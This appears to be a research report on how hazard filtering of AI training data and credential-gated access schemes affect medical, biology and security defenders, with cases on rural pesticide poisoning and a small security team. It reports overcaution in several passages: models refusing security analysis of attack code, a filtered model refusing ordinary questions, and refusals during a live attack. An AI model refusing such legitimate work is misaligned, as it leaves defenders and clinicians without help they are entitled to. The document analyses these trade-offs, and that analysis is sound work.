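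OpenEvidence checks its users through the National Provider Identifier, a number that the US government issues to health professionals. A librarian quoted in Mount Sinai's *OpenEvidence as Learning Tool* had no such number and was limited to two searches a day in 2024. An emergency doctor in the United States can easily get full access, but a hazmat firefighter or a health officer without a clinical licence may not.

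### MedGemma and its base model

MedGemma is a clearer example of inheritance because Google names the base model. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes a family of open-weight models made by training Gemma 3, a general model, further on medical text and images. The largest have 27 billion parameters. A hospital can run them on its own computers, so patient data stays in the building and no internet connection is needed. According to Google's *MedGemma model card* on Hugging Face, anyone with an account can download the model after accepting the terms of use, and Google approves requests at once.

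Further training raised the MedQA score from 74.9% for Gemma 3 to 87.7% for the 27-billion-parameter text model. Google lists MedQA among its datasets, so practice on similar questions may explain part of the gain. The model also improved on five other text tests, including one made from African medical exams, but none of the six tests is specifically about poisoning, bioterror agents or radiation.

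MedGemma's additional training probably added little knowledge of these subjects, so what it knows about nerve agents probably comes mostly from Gemma 3. The public datasets that Google names consist largely of images with descriptions, such as chest and knee X-rays and pictures of skin lesions and cancer tissue. One contains biomedical papers with their illustrations, which could include some toxicology, and Google also licensed private datasets that it doesn't describe in detail.

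It is unclear whether Gemma 3 has a gap there. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) cite it as one of several production models whose developers filter their training data, but don't discuss which subjects Google removed. A hospital could find out more by asking MedGemma about the relevant poisons and infections and having a specialist check the answers.

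Google's *MedGemma* overview says that the model isn't yet clinical-grade for interpreting images and that developers should validate any version they adapt. It also suggests connecting the model to other tools, including web search. A hospital could use these tools to supply missing hazard guidance, but it would need a working internet connection or its own copy of the documents.

### Experiments that removed medicine

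Nobody appears to have compared a medical system built from a hazard-filtered model with one built from an unfiltered model. Two groups have gone further and removed medical knowledge itself. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford chose medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. They wanted to remove it while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology.

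One filter deleted every document that a classifier judged to be medical, about 18% of the collection. Half the tokens in those documents weren't medical, so this also removed much harmless text. The filter still let some medical text through, because about three-quarters of all documents contain at least a few medical tokens. A second filter hid only the medical tokens and kept the rest of each document.

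To measure the effect, the researchers used loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts a text. They took a filtered model's loss on medical papers and worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

The 7,000-fold slowdown mentioned earlier is for the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, and the stronger form of token filtering. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

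The sample answers show how this could affect a user. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The model with document filtering also mentioned food, but it gave the wrong causes, such as *Salmonella* and toxins from fungi. A model with a milder form of token filtering listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Any doctor would reject that answer as absurd, so the document-filtered model's answer is more dangerous because it sounds reasonable.

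A developer can reduce that danger by training the model to decline questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford gave their models the same short training in refusing medical questions. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filters for hazardous text usually remove whole documents, so developers who use them may also get a model that refuses ordinary questions.

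The figure of 7,000 describes a model that keeps training on filtered text, whereas a hospital would add the missing medical text. It therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to restore medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured something closer to the hospital's case in *DETER*. At EPFL, a Swiss technical university, they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters after filtering out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens.

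They then added a second safeguard, which they call suppression. Every 50 training steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical text. In simplified form, with *θ* for the parameters, *η* for the step size and ∇ℓ for the direction in which the model's prediction error rises fastest:

ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇ℓ(kept text)

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *cη*∇ℓ(removed medical text)

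The first step makes the kept text more probable, and the second makes the medical text less probable. The number *c* controls the strength of the suppression. The method therefore trains the model to be bad at a subject, which goes further than leaving the subject out of the training data.

Next, the researchers trained the finished models on PubMed papers until the models predicted held-out papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 17 papers, assuming 6,000 tokens per paper. With suppression it needed 2.09 million tokens, or roughly 350 papers, about 20 times as many. That is still only 0.010% of the text the model saw in pretraining.

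### What a hospital would inherit

From these numbers, it seems a hospital could restore such a model's medical knowledge with a small library. But predicting medical papers is easier than answering medical questions, because much of a paper's predictability comes from its style and vocabulary. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the training well past that point, the model with suppression still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* didn't fully catch up on questions either. If a hospital stopped training when the model began to write fluently about medicine, the model could still give wrong answers.

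Another drawback for a hospital is that suppression made the model worse at biology as well as medicine, though the effect on biology was much smaller. A developer who bought or downloaded such a model might have to restore its performance in biology too, and would first have to know that the original developer had used suppression.

A filter aimed only at hazards would leave much more medical text in the training data than one aimed at all of medicine. Rathi and Radford define medicine to include symptoms, diagnoses, drugs, physiology, virology and every kind of disease. The extra-weak hazard filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents. If a hospital started from a model trained with a narrow hazard filter, the model would cover pneumonia, strokes and ordinary drug overdoses but have gaps on a few rare subjects.

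Standard medical exams could easily miss those holes. Suppose that five questions in a 500-question sample depend on the filtered knowledge. An unfiltered model answers all five, and a filtered one guesses among four options, so it loses three-quarters of them on average:

5 × 0.75 ÷ 500 = 0.75 percentage points

In the comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues, OpenEvidence's MedQA score had a margin of error from 86.6% to 92.0%, so the test could not reliably detect a loss of 0.75 points. The hospital would have to write its own test of poisoning, radiation and rare infections, ideally starting from symptoms as they appear in the emergency room.

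A large laboratory that makes a health product from its own model can avoid the gap in hazard knowledge, because it still has the documents it removed. Rathi and Radford propose that a developer could release a filtered model to the public and train the removed material back into a version for trusted users. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer, since filtering has most of its effect early in training. A hospital working from the public version would have to find equivalent text itself.

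### Models of proteins and viruses

Specialist biology models work on sequences rather than ordinary text. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids that scientists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings, and researchers can then use it to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. These estimates help people who design vaccines or track new variants of a virus. They don't directly help emergency doctors, so any loss from filtering these models falls mainly on laboratory specialists.

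Developers already filter the training data of some AI models built for medicine and biology. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2, a model of whole genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made it considerably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. A vaccine researcher who switches from a filtered general model to a specialist one could therefore find a similar gap.

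To measure the effect more carefully, Maiwald and colleagues trained pairs of models with the architecture of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained without viral proteins. The researchers compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 means that both rank the mutations in the same order. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both.

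The loss varied greatly between viruses. At the largest size, filtering reduced the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. On a related test, filtering tended to hurt most for the families that the unfiltered model handled best, so an influenza researcher may lose little because even the unfiltered model handled influenza poorly. There were few laboratory tests (six and nine), and the team trained each model only once.

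In the 650-million-parameter models, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 42 times as many sequences as removing only proteins from viruses that infect people, but it damaged the prediction of viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. A developer who cares about animal or plant disease research could choose the narrower filter and still get most of the reduction in viral protein prediction.

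The filter was easy to undo. Training the filtered models on the missing viral proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end processor and cost less than $80, though it made predictions for other proteins slightly worse. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimate excludes the work of finding and preparing the sequences, but most of them are public.

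A vaccine laboratory with someone who can train models therefore loses little from the filtering, provided that the staff know what the developer removed. The filter is also weak protection against misuse, because others could undo it in the same way. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to control access to the models themselves or to the sequences. Restricting the sequences would make the filter harder to undo, but defenders without permission to use them would also lose this cheap way to repair the model.

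## Pesticide poisoning in a rural clinic far from a poison centre

Unlike a vaccine laboratory, which can repair a filtered protein model, a rural clinic has nobody who can train models, and it may have no poison specialist to call. Many rural clinics regularly treat chemical poisonings because farming families keep pesticides at home. Organophosphate pesticides disable the same enzyme as sarin and cause the same cholinergic syndrome.

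*Quality improvement strategies in the management of poisoning*, a systematic review, puts more than 80% of poisoning incidents in low- and middle-income countries. Many are self-poisonings. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, and WHO's *Suicide prevention* attributes almost 20% of suicides to pesticides:

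727,000 × 0.2 ≈ 145,000

That makes slightly fewer than 400 deaths a day, without counting accidents.

### How Kapsowar treats it

Kapsowar Mission Hospital in western Kenya often treats organophosphate poisoning, but it has no ventilators or intensive care unit. WHO's protocol calls for a breathing tube, a ventilator and transfer to a better equipped hospital. Many of Kapsowar's patients can't afford a transfer or might not survive the journey, and only 22 of Kenya's 47 counties have an intensive care unit. *A Sustainable Treatment Protocol for Organophosphate Poisoning in Rural Kenya* (Koleski, Aldulaimi and Nthusi, 2026) describes what the hospital does instead.

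The patient or the family usually tells staff what happened. Staff wash out the stomach through a tube passed down the nose and give activated charcoal, which binds some of the poison. They give fluids through a drip, lay drowsy patients on their side and inject atropine.

Many protocols double each dose of atropine until the patient's pulse and blood pressure reach a target. A patient who needs six doses, starting from 1 mg, then uses:

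1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 mg

When Kapsowar tried doubling the atropine dose, it ran out of the drug and had none for some patients. Its doctors now give 1 mg at a time, no more often than every 15 minutes, and lengthen the interval as the patient improves. They sometimes have to accept a lower blood pressure than they would like until the body has cleared more of the poison.

All 75 patients admitted between 2021 and 2023 survived, not counting one man who died within ten minutes of arriving. The result is encouraging, but with only 75 patients, the true death rate could still be as high as about 4%, and Koleski and colleagues had no comparison group. They also searched the records for accidental poisoning codes, so they may have missed patients recorded as having harmed themselves. The staff had years of practice with the protocol and watched patients closely.

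Kenya has also banned the more toxic organophosphates, which probably made these patients easier to save. Such bans are likely to prevent more deaths than any adviser at the bedside could. In Sri Lanka, which also banned highly toxic pesticides, deaths from self-poisoning fell from 40 per 100,000 people a year in the late 1990s to just over 10, according to Our World in Data.

Kapsowar's doctors could find the standard advice but couldn't apply it. WHO's protocol called for a ventilator, which they didn't have, and doubling the atropine dose would have used up the pharmacy's supply. Even a model that reproduced this advice perfectly wouldn't have solved these problems. The doctors worked out an alternative by reading medical journals and adjusting the doses to what they saw. A capable model might have saved them some reading, if someone had told it how much atropine they had.

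### When nobody knows what the patient swallowed

The family can't always name the poison. The bottle may have lost its label, the label may be in a language nobody at the clinic reads, or there may be no bottle. *Fatal cases associated with eating chapatti contaminated with organophosphate in Tororo District* describes a 2015 poisoning from food in eastern Uganda. Such food doesn't always smell of chemicals or taste bitter.

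A label in a foreign language is the easiest of these problems to solve. A general model can translate a photograph of it, and a hazard filter shouldn't damage that ability. The clinician then needs to know what kind of chemical the active ingredient is. WHO publishes a list of pesticides with their chemical types, so a filtered model with the list in its prompt could probably look it up.

Without a label, the clinician has to identify the poison from the patient's signs. Organophosphates and carbamates, two groups of insecticides, cause much the same syndrome, and atropine treats both. But some weedkillers damage the lungs, and extra oxygen can make that damage worse, so treating every farm poisoning as organophosphate poisoning could do harm. A poison specialist on the telephone would ask about pupils, sweating and breathing, and which crops the family grows. A model with good toxicology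 knowledge could suggest the same questions, and this is the task where a filtered model is most likely to fall short.

A doctor in a small clinic also has to judge which patients can wait for an ambulance to a larger hospital. That depends on the road and on how the patient is breathing as much as on toxicology. *Acetylcholinesterase inhibitor insecticides related acute poisoning, availability and sales* reports that primary care clinics in Anuradhapura, a farming district in Sri Lanka, have enough atropine. But the country lists pralidoxime, which can free the enzyme that the pesticide blocks, as essential only for larger hospitals, and ventilators are scarce outside them. Most patients therefore end up at the province's one teaching hospital.

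Guidance written for doctors there has existed for more than twenty years. *Early management after self-poisoning with an organophosphorus or carbamate pesticide* (Eddleston, Dawson and colleagues, 2004) is a treatment protocol for junior doctors. The group that published it included doctors from the hospitals in Anuradhapura and nearby Polonnaruwa. It is free to read, and a clinic can print it.

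### How a chemical weapons filter could remove farm medicine

Medical writing about these pesticides often mentions nerve agents, because both work in the same way. *Suicide by poisoning in Pakistan*, a clinical review, names the insecticides malathion and parathion in the same sentence as sarin, tabun and VX. A chemical filter that listed nerve agents and used the two-term rule from *Deep Ignorance* would delete the whole review, including its advice on treatment.

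It would keep the paper by Koleski and colleagues, who don't name any nerve agent. What a model learned about pesticide poisoning could then depend on whether an author mentioned sarin in passing. A classifier that judges the whole document might keep both papers, or remove both because they describe poisons that attack the nervous system.

This is an inference, because neither Anthropic's experiment nor *Deep Ignorance* tested a filter on guidance about pesticide poisoning. Even a carelessly designed filter would probably leave enough farm safety leaflets and veterinary text for a model to learn that organophosphates are dangerous and that atropine is the antidote. The details that Kapsowar's doctors had to work out, such as what to do when atropine is running low, appear in far fewer documents, so a filter could more easily remove most of those documents.

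Retrieval could restore a filtered model's access to the Pakistani review, but the review shows why such a model needs good documents. It lists glyphosate, a weedkiller, among the organophosphates and says that organophosphates disable the enzyme. Glyphosate is chemically related to them but has no important effect on the enzyme, and atropine isn't the treatment for it. A filtered model might miss the error and recommend atropine for a patient who had swallowed glyphosate.

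### Poison centres and what else a clinic can use

On 1 January 2023, only 47% of WHO's member states had a poison centre, according to figures that Prodanchuk and Basanets (2024) cite. WHO has 194 members, so about 103 countries had none. *Uncovering the Hidden Burden of Pharmaceutical Poisoning in High-Income and Low-Middle-Income Countries* names the African, Eastern Mediterranean and Western Pacific regions as the worst served.

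Poorer countries are less likely than average to have a poison centre. *Epidemiology, risk factors, and strategies to prevent and manage poisonings*, a systematic review, reports that in 2021 only 42% of lower-middle-income countries had one and no low-income country did. However, Burundi, a low-income country, opened one that year, according to *Poison control in resource poor areas* (2024). Nepal has since opened its first institution-based poison centre, at a teaching hospital in Kathmandu (Kharel, Ghimire and colleagues, 2024, *Establishment of the First Institution-Based Poison Information Center in Nepal*).

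Thailand's poison centre advised on more than 29,000 poisonings in 2020 and helped to deliver antidotes. But several African centres have reported trouble accessing a toxicology database or computers and communications equipment, so a doctor who calls one may reach someone with few references. African centres have had a regional network since 2018. Seventeen countries attended a meeting of the network in June 2023, which the UK Health Security Agency co-hosted.

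The clinic's other options each need something that it may not have. The entries below on cost and language are approximate:

| Substitute | What it supplies | Cost | Language | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's treatment guidance | Standard care, assuming a ventilator and plenty of atropine | Free | Mainly English | Needed once, to download it |
| Poison centre, national or in a neighbouring country | Advice on this patient | Often only the call | Depends on the centre | Telephone signal |
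| TOXBASE | A page of advice on each poison | Users outside Britain have to arrange access | English | Internet |
| Messaging group of colleagues | Experience of the same shortages | Mobile data | Whatever the members speak | Mobile data |
| Printed local protocol | Steps that fit the clinic's own stock | Staff time and paper | Any the clinic chooses | None |

TOXBASE is the online database of Britain's National Poisons Information Service. It is more useful than a general handbook if someone knows which product is involved, but a clinic has to sign up before the patient arrives. In a messaging group, a doctor from the next district may know which hospital still has atropine, information that no database records. But the answer depends on who is awake to reply, and nobody checks it.

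WHO's *INTOX Network of Poisons Centres* links more than 200 specialists in over 75 countries through a closed e-mail group. Its members work in poison centres, treatment units and laboratories, so a clinician in a small clinic could use it only through a member they know. Even then, an e-mail may go unanswered for hours.

For known organophosphate poisoning, the printed protocol is probably the best of these. It works during a power cut, and it can account for what the pharmacy stocks. It won't help much when the bottle is unlabelled and the signs are confusing, and in a country without a poison centre the clinician may then have no specialist to ask.

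### AI Consult in Penda's clinics

The best evidence on general models in clinics like these comes from Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the notes, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o with a summary of the relevant guidelines. The clinician then sees a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing.

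Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool in 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors marked the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, and from this the error rate without it follows:

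1 ÷ 18.1 ≈ 5.5 percentage points

5.5 ÷ 16% ≈ 35% of visits

So the panel found a diagnostic error in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. The same calculation gives treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool and 48% with it. But the panel judged the care from clinicians' notes, and a tool that prompts fuller notes can appear to improve care even if it doesn't. When Penda telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were no better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and chose the doctors on the panel.

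Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool again improved the notes, and it cost about four cents a patient, while Kapsowar's atropine treatment costs over $200.

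Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. They rated 42, about one in 24, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians ignored 232 alerts altogether. The reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

The study was also too small to detect rare successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with her decision to refer him. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One such child, or one poisoned farmer, would hardly change an average over thousands of patients with coughs and fevers.

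The trial excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or was too confused to consent, so it would not have included a severely poisoned farmer. Its clinics were urban and well run, so the tool might help more in a weaker rural clinic, if the connection held.

OpenAI applied its CBRN filters to GPT-4o's training data, so GPT-4o was to some extent a filtered model. Penda's results therefore suggest that a model can remain useful for ordinary primary care after hazard filtering. They don't show how the filter affected GPT-4o's knowledge of organophosphates, and there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

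Penda designed the tool so that any other model could replace GPT-4o. If a clinic network switched to a cheaper model with a stricter filter, clinicians would see the same colour-coded screen. They might then get a green tick beside a missed poisoning, which could be worse than having no tool.

### Language and connection

Penda's clinicians presumably wrote their notes in English, since doctors from around the world could mark them. Models usually do worse in languages with little text online, so these results may not hold for a clinician who types in Swahili or Sinhala. Agweyu and colleagues also worry that most training text comes from rich countries' health systems and fits local diseases and shortages poorly.

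*Clinical Management of Wasp Stings Using Large Language Models* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a little evidence from another setting, China, though it concerns wasp stings. The researchers put 50 questions to four chatbots in August 2024. Some members of the panel that wrote and marked the questions had helped write the Chinese consensus on treating stings. Averaged over the ten topics, the accuracy marks come to about 4.6 out of 5 for Claude Pro, 4.0 for ChatGPT, and 3.8 and 3.5 for two versions of ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu. (The paper's summary gives ChatGPT 4.5, which can't be right if only 13.9% of its marks were fives.) The locally made model was therefore no better at locally written questions, but this is little evidence about languages for which nobody has built a large model.

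The tool also depends on a steady internet connection. Penda keeps its records on remote servers, and even in Nairobi the advice at first came too slowly to be useful. Engineers later cut the average wait to under three seconds. A clinic with a weak signal could use a telephone instead. GeekWire reports that PATH, a health non-profit involved in the Kenyan trial, has started a smaller trial in Nigeria with a toll-free hotline.

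The clinic could also download an open-weight model and run it on a laptop. But models that small contain less knowledge to begin with, and developers have the most reason to filter hazard knowledge out of open-weight models. The clinics that most need an offline model may therefore be choosing among those with the largest gaps.

### A poor adviser or none

One objection to filtering is that a general model may be the only adviser a clinician can reach at night in a country without a poison centre. Mobile phones are common in most of these countries. If the clinician would otherwise have to guess, a model that is right most of the time could save lives, and filtering would remove that help from people who have very little else.

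Others could answer that a clinic loses little by going without an adviser that gives one unsafe alert in 24. Penda could tolerate that rate because a trained clinician had already examined the patient and written a plan, and could overrule the tool. A frightened health worker with a convulsing patient and no plan is much less able to notice a wrong dose. The tool's alerts about coughs and fevers also don't show how often a model would be wrong about poisons. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models handled common organophosphate cases quickly and accurately, but those are also the cases that a printed protocol covers.

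The second argument seems stronger when the poison is known. Filtering then does Kapsowar almost no harm, because its staff have a protocol that suits their pharmacy better than a model's first answer would. The first argument is stronger when the bottle is unlabelled or a family has fallen ill after a meal. The protocol doesn't identify the poison, and a list of possible causes with the signs that distinguish them could help even if the model ranked them badly, since the clinician can check the patient's pupils and skin against it. Losing that list would matter more in this clinic than in a city hospital, because the clinic has no poison centre to call.

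## Access by credential: who gets the restricted model or source

Anyone can download WHO's treatment guidance or REMM without identifying themselves, but developers offer their least restricted AI models for security and biology only to users who have passed a check. Under these trusted access schemes, the models refuse fewer requests, and no scheme is known to supply knowledge that a hazard filter removed. But a developer that filtered its public model would probably offer an unfiltered version through a similar scheme, so the current rules give some idea of which defenders would get it.

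### What OpenAI and Anthropic unlock

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which Hugging Face joined only after the first analysis of its breach, is now called Daybreak. In August, OpenAI announced two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue switches off the classifiers that screen security requests to general models, so defenders can use those models for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for security, and is for people who have permission to attack a system to test it.

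One of OpenAI's internal tests measures how often a model carries out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. The announcement doesn't include completion rates for reading an attack log or decoding a malicious script, so it's hard to tell how much Blue would have helped Hugging Face's responders.

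OpenAI restricts its strongest models more tightly. According to its overview of the scheme, in November 2026 Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on Astra, though the company was working on doing so. Fortune (2026) reported that when Astra first came out in September, it went to a small group of organisations that OpenAI declined to name. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the group included any small defenders.

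Anthropic releases the same model under two names. Claude Fable is public, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and Claude Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted for vetted users. Anthropic released the first pair in June 2026 and version 5.1 in September, which 5.2 has since replaced. Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to members of Project Glasswing, which it launched in April with eleven partners in critical infrastructure, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. By June the project had about 200 member organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

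Because the two versions are the same model, a difference between their scores shows how much the safeguards lower performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. The small gap suggests that the safeguards seldom interfere with science in general, but the gap could be much larger for someone who works on toxins or viruses. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that Anthropic's system could redirect biology requests from Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.

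Biologists can ask for fewer restrictions through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. In September, IntuitionLabs described the programme as invitation-only, but Anthropic now lets researchers apply. A poison specialist at a university might qualify. An emergency doctor or a county health officer is less clearly eligible, and a volunteer firefighter almost certainly wouldn't qualify. The only other programme Anthropic offers is for security teams.

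### What applicants have to prove

By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* and its other help pages set the conditions in the middle column below. Anthropic's conditions for its Cyber Verification Program were broadly similar.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults on a paid plan, for Blue only; organisations, for Blue or Red | Individuals and organisations |
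| Proof | Identity check for individuals, business check for organisations | Identity check, sometimes with a live selfie; organisations also give a legal name, address and registration number |
| Security | A physical sign-in key for individuals; single sign-on for Red | Multi-factor sign-in; software access keys replaced at least every seven days |
| Time to a decision | None stated | Two business days, as a target |
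| Records | OpenAI monitors use; customers arrange zero retention separately | Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default |
| Limits | Internal work only; not available in every region | Internal work only; Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access |

The two-day target comes from Anthropic's help pages and isn't guaranteed. Students may have trouble even with the identity check, because Anthropic apparently doesn't accept student cards or employee badges.

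Failed checks are hard to challenge. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, support staff can't overturn or explain a denial, although some applicants can try again. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. That summer it also found a fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the people affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

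Foreign partners, such as hospitals or national security agencies, could also lose access because of a US government decision, even if they pass every check. After the government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5 became unavailable. Anthropic later announced that it had restored access for "a set of US organizations", but the announcement didn't mention Glasswing members in other countries.

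CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has written that it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But any scheme with an eligibility review does decide this, at least for the strongest tools. The decision may well be justified, though it makes access depend a good deal on the reviewers' idea of a normal defender.

### Defenders without a credential

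Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security teams face high refusal rates across the leading models. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked his analysis of attack code. His substitute was an older, hosted model that Anthropic could retire.

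A credential can remove the restriction. AppSec Santa's writer describes how Claude treated the same computer worm differently after Anthropic approved the writer's application to the Cyber Verification Program.

A developer said that AI models began refusing requests in the middle of an attack in October 2026, in an incident linked to the open-source coding tool OpenCode, until someone granted special access. The claim comes from a social media post that an aggregator relayed. No fuller account seems to have appeared, so it's unclear which models refused, how long the refusals lasted or whether they did any damage. The Hugging Face breach is much better evidence that safeguards can block defenders in an emergency.

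### A four-person team applies on a Friday evening

Suppose a small non-profit looks after the computers of six rural clinics. Its security team is a manager, two analysts and a 17-year-old student on a placement. On a Friday evening, they find an unreadable script on one clinic's server, and the hosted model they normally use declines to decode it. They apply for access to a less restricted model.

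The non-profit is a registered organisation, so the business check should go smoothly. The security conditions are harder to meet. The non-profit's software uses an access key that nobody has changed for a year, which would fail Anthropic's seven-day rule. An analyst can fix that in an hour, but from 15 December 2026 Anthropic requires sign-in methods that resist phishing and bans long-lived keys. A large company probably has a system that issues temporary keys, but a team of four may have to learn how to build one.

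The analysts could apply to OpenAI as individuals instead. Each would need a paid plan and a physical key, which they are unlikely to find in a shop that evening. They also can't use this route if their employer manages their accounts. OpenAI would turn the student down for being under 18.

The biggest problem is who owns the computers. OpenAI allows work on other people's systems if the owner has explicitly authorised it, but it excludes security services that an organisation offers to outsiders. The team's work fits both descriptions, so it would have to ask OpenAI which rule applies, and it could well need a separate partner agreement. Anthropic also limits approved users to internal work and has different rules for products that serve clients.

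A clinic could apply in its own name, since it owns the server. But it has no security staff, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* allows a customer to give access only to its own personnel, so the clinic would need OpenAI's written consent to share its login with the non-profit. If anyone broke the terms using that login, the clinic would have to cover claims against OpenAI without the usual limit on liability. A manager would probably want a lawyer to read these terms before signing, which is difficult to arrange at the weekend.

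Even if nothing goes wrong, the team may wait too long. Two business days from Friday evening end on Tuesday evening, four days later. The Hugging Face intruder averaged one action every 22 seconds. At that pace, an intruder in the clinic's network would have time for:

4 × 86,400 ÷ 22 ≈ 15,700 actions

By then, the team will have used older tools, such as a sandbox and CyberChef, or paid for outside help. If it has neither the skill nor the money, it may disconnect the server and leave the clinic without its records.

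A volunteer fire company that wants help with an unknown gas wouldn't reach these checks, because neither Daybreak nor Anthropic's two programmes are for chemical emergencies. It could still use the guidebook and CHEMTREC.

### Enrolling before the attack

Applying months earlier would have spared the non-profit the wait and given its team time to buy keys, consult a lawyer and settle the question about its clients. The team could also have tried the model on an old attack log to find out whether Blue access is enough. Small size doesn't seem to disqualify applicants. AppSec Santa describes Anthropic's security programme as open to independent researchers and small firms. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu outlines his own application and mentions that he had also enrolled in OpenAI's scheme.

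An association could do much of this work for its members. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI announced a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves US public bodies such as towns, schools and hospitals. The first group, from local government and water systems, gets Daybreak access, training and hands-on help. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, with priority for utilities, local governments, non-profits and others with little money for security. After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities access, technical help and up to $1 million in credits. So the company can enrol people during an emergency, at least when it hears about them.

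OpenAI hasn't published results from the pilot. A town that can't afford the association's membership fee might not get access this way either. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, the subsidy consists of credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants users to spend within six months. A utility that builds its procedures around the model may have to pay for it once the credit is gone. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that registering interest guarantees neither access nor a timeline.

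There are also many potential applicants. By September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The United States alone has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so even if every approval had gone to a water utility, 96% of them would still lack approval. Most will probably reach these models through a supplier, if at all. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services that use its security models, and a small utility could buy one without applying for access itself. But the supplier route isn't open to everyone either. According to a reply in the thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program* on the coding tool Cursor's forum, enterprise teams can get the programme through Cursor but individual subscribers can't.

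Users also have to maintain their enrolment. An individual can lose Daybreak approval by letting the right plan lapse or removing the physical key from the account. Someone who loses every sign-in method has to wait 48 hours to recover the account, even with a valid recovery key. Some Anthropic programmes cap the number of users, and Anthropic warns that if an organisation exceeds the cap, its assigned workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. A team that adds outside responders during an attack could therefore lose access.

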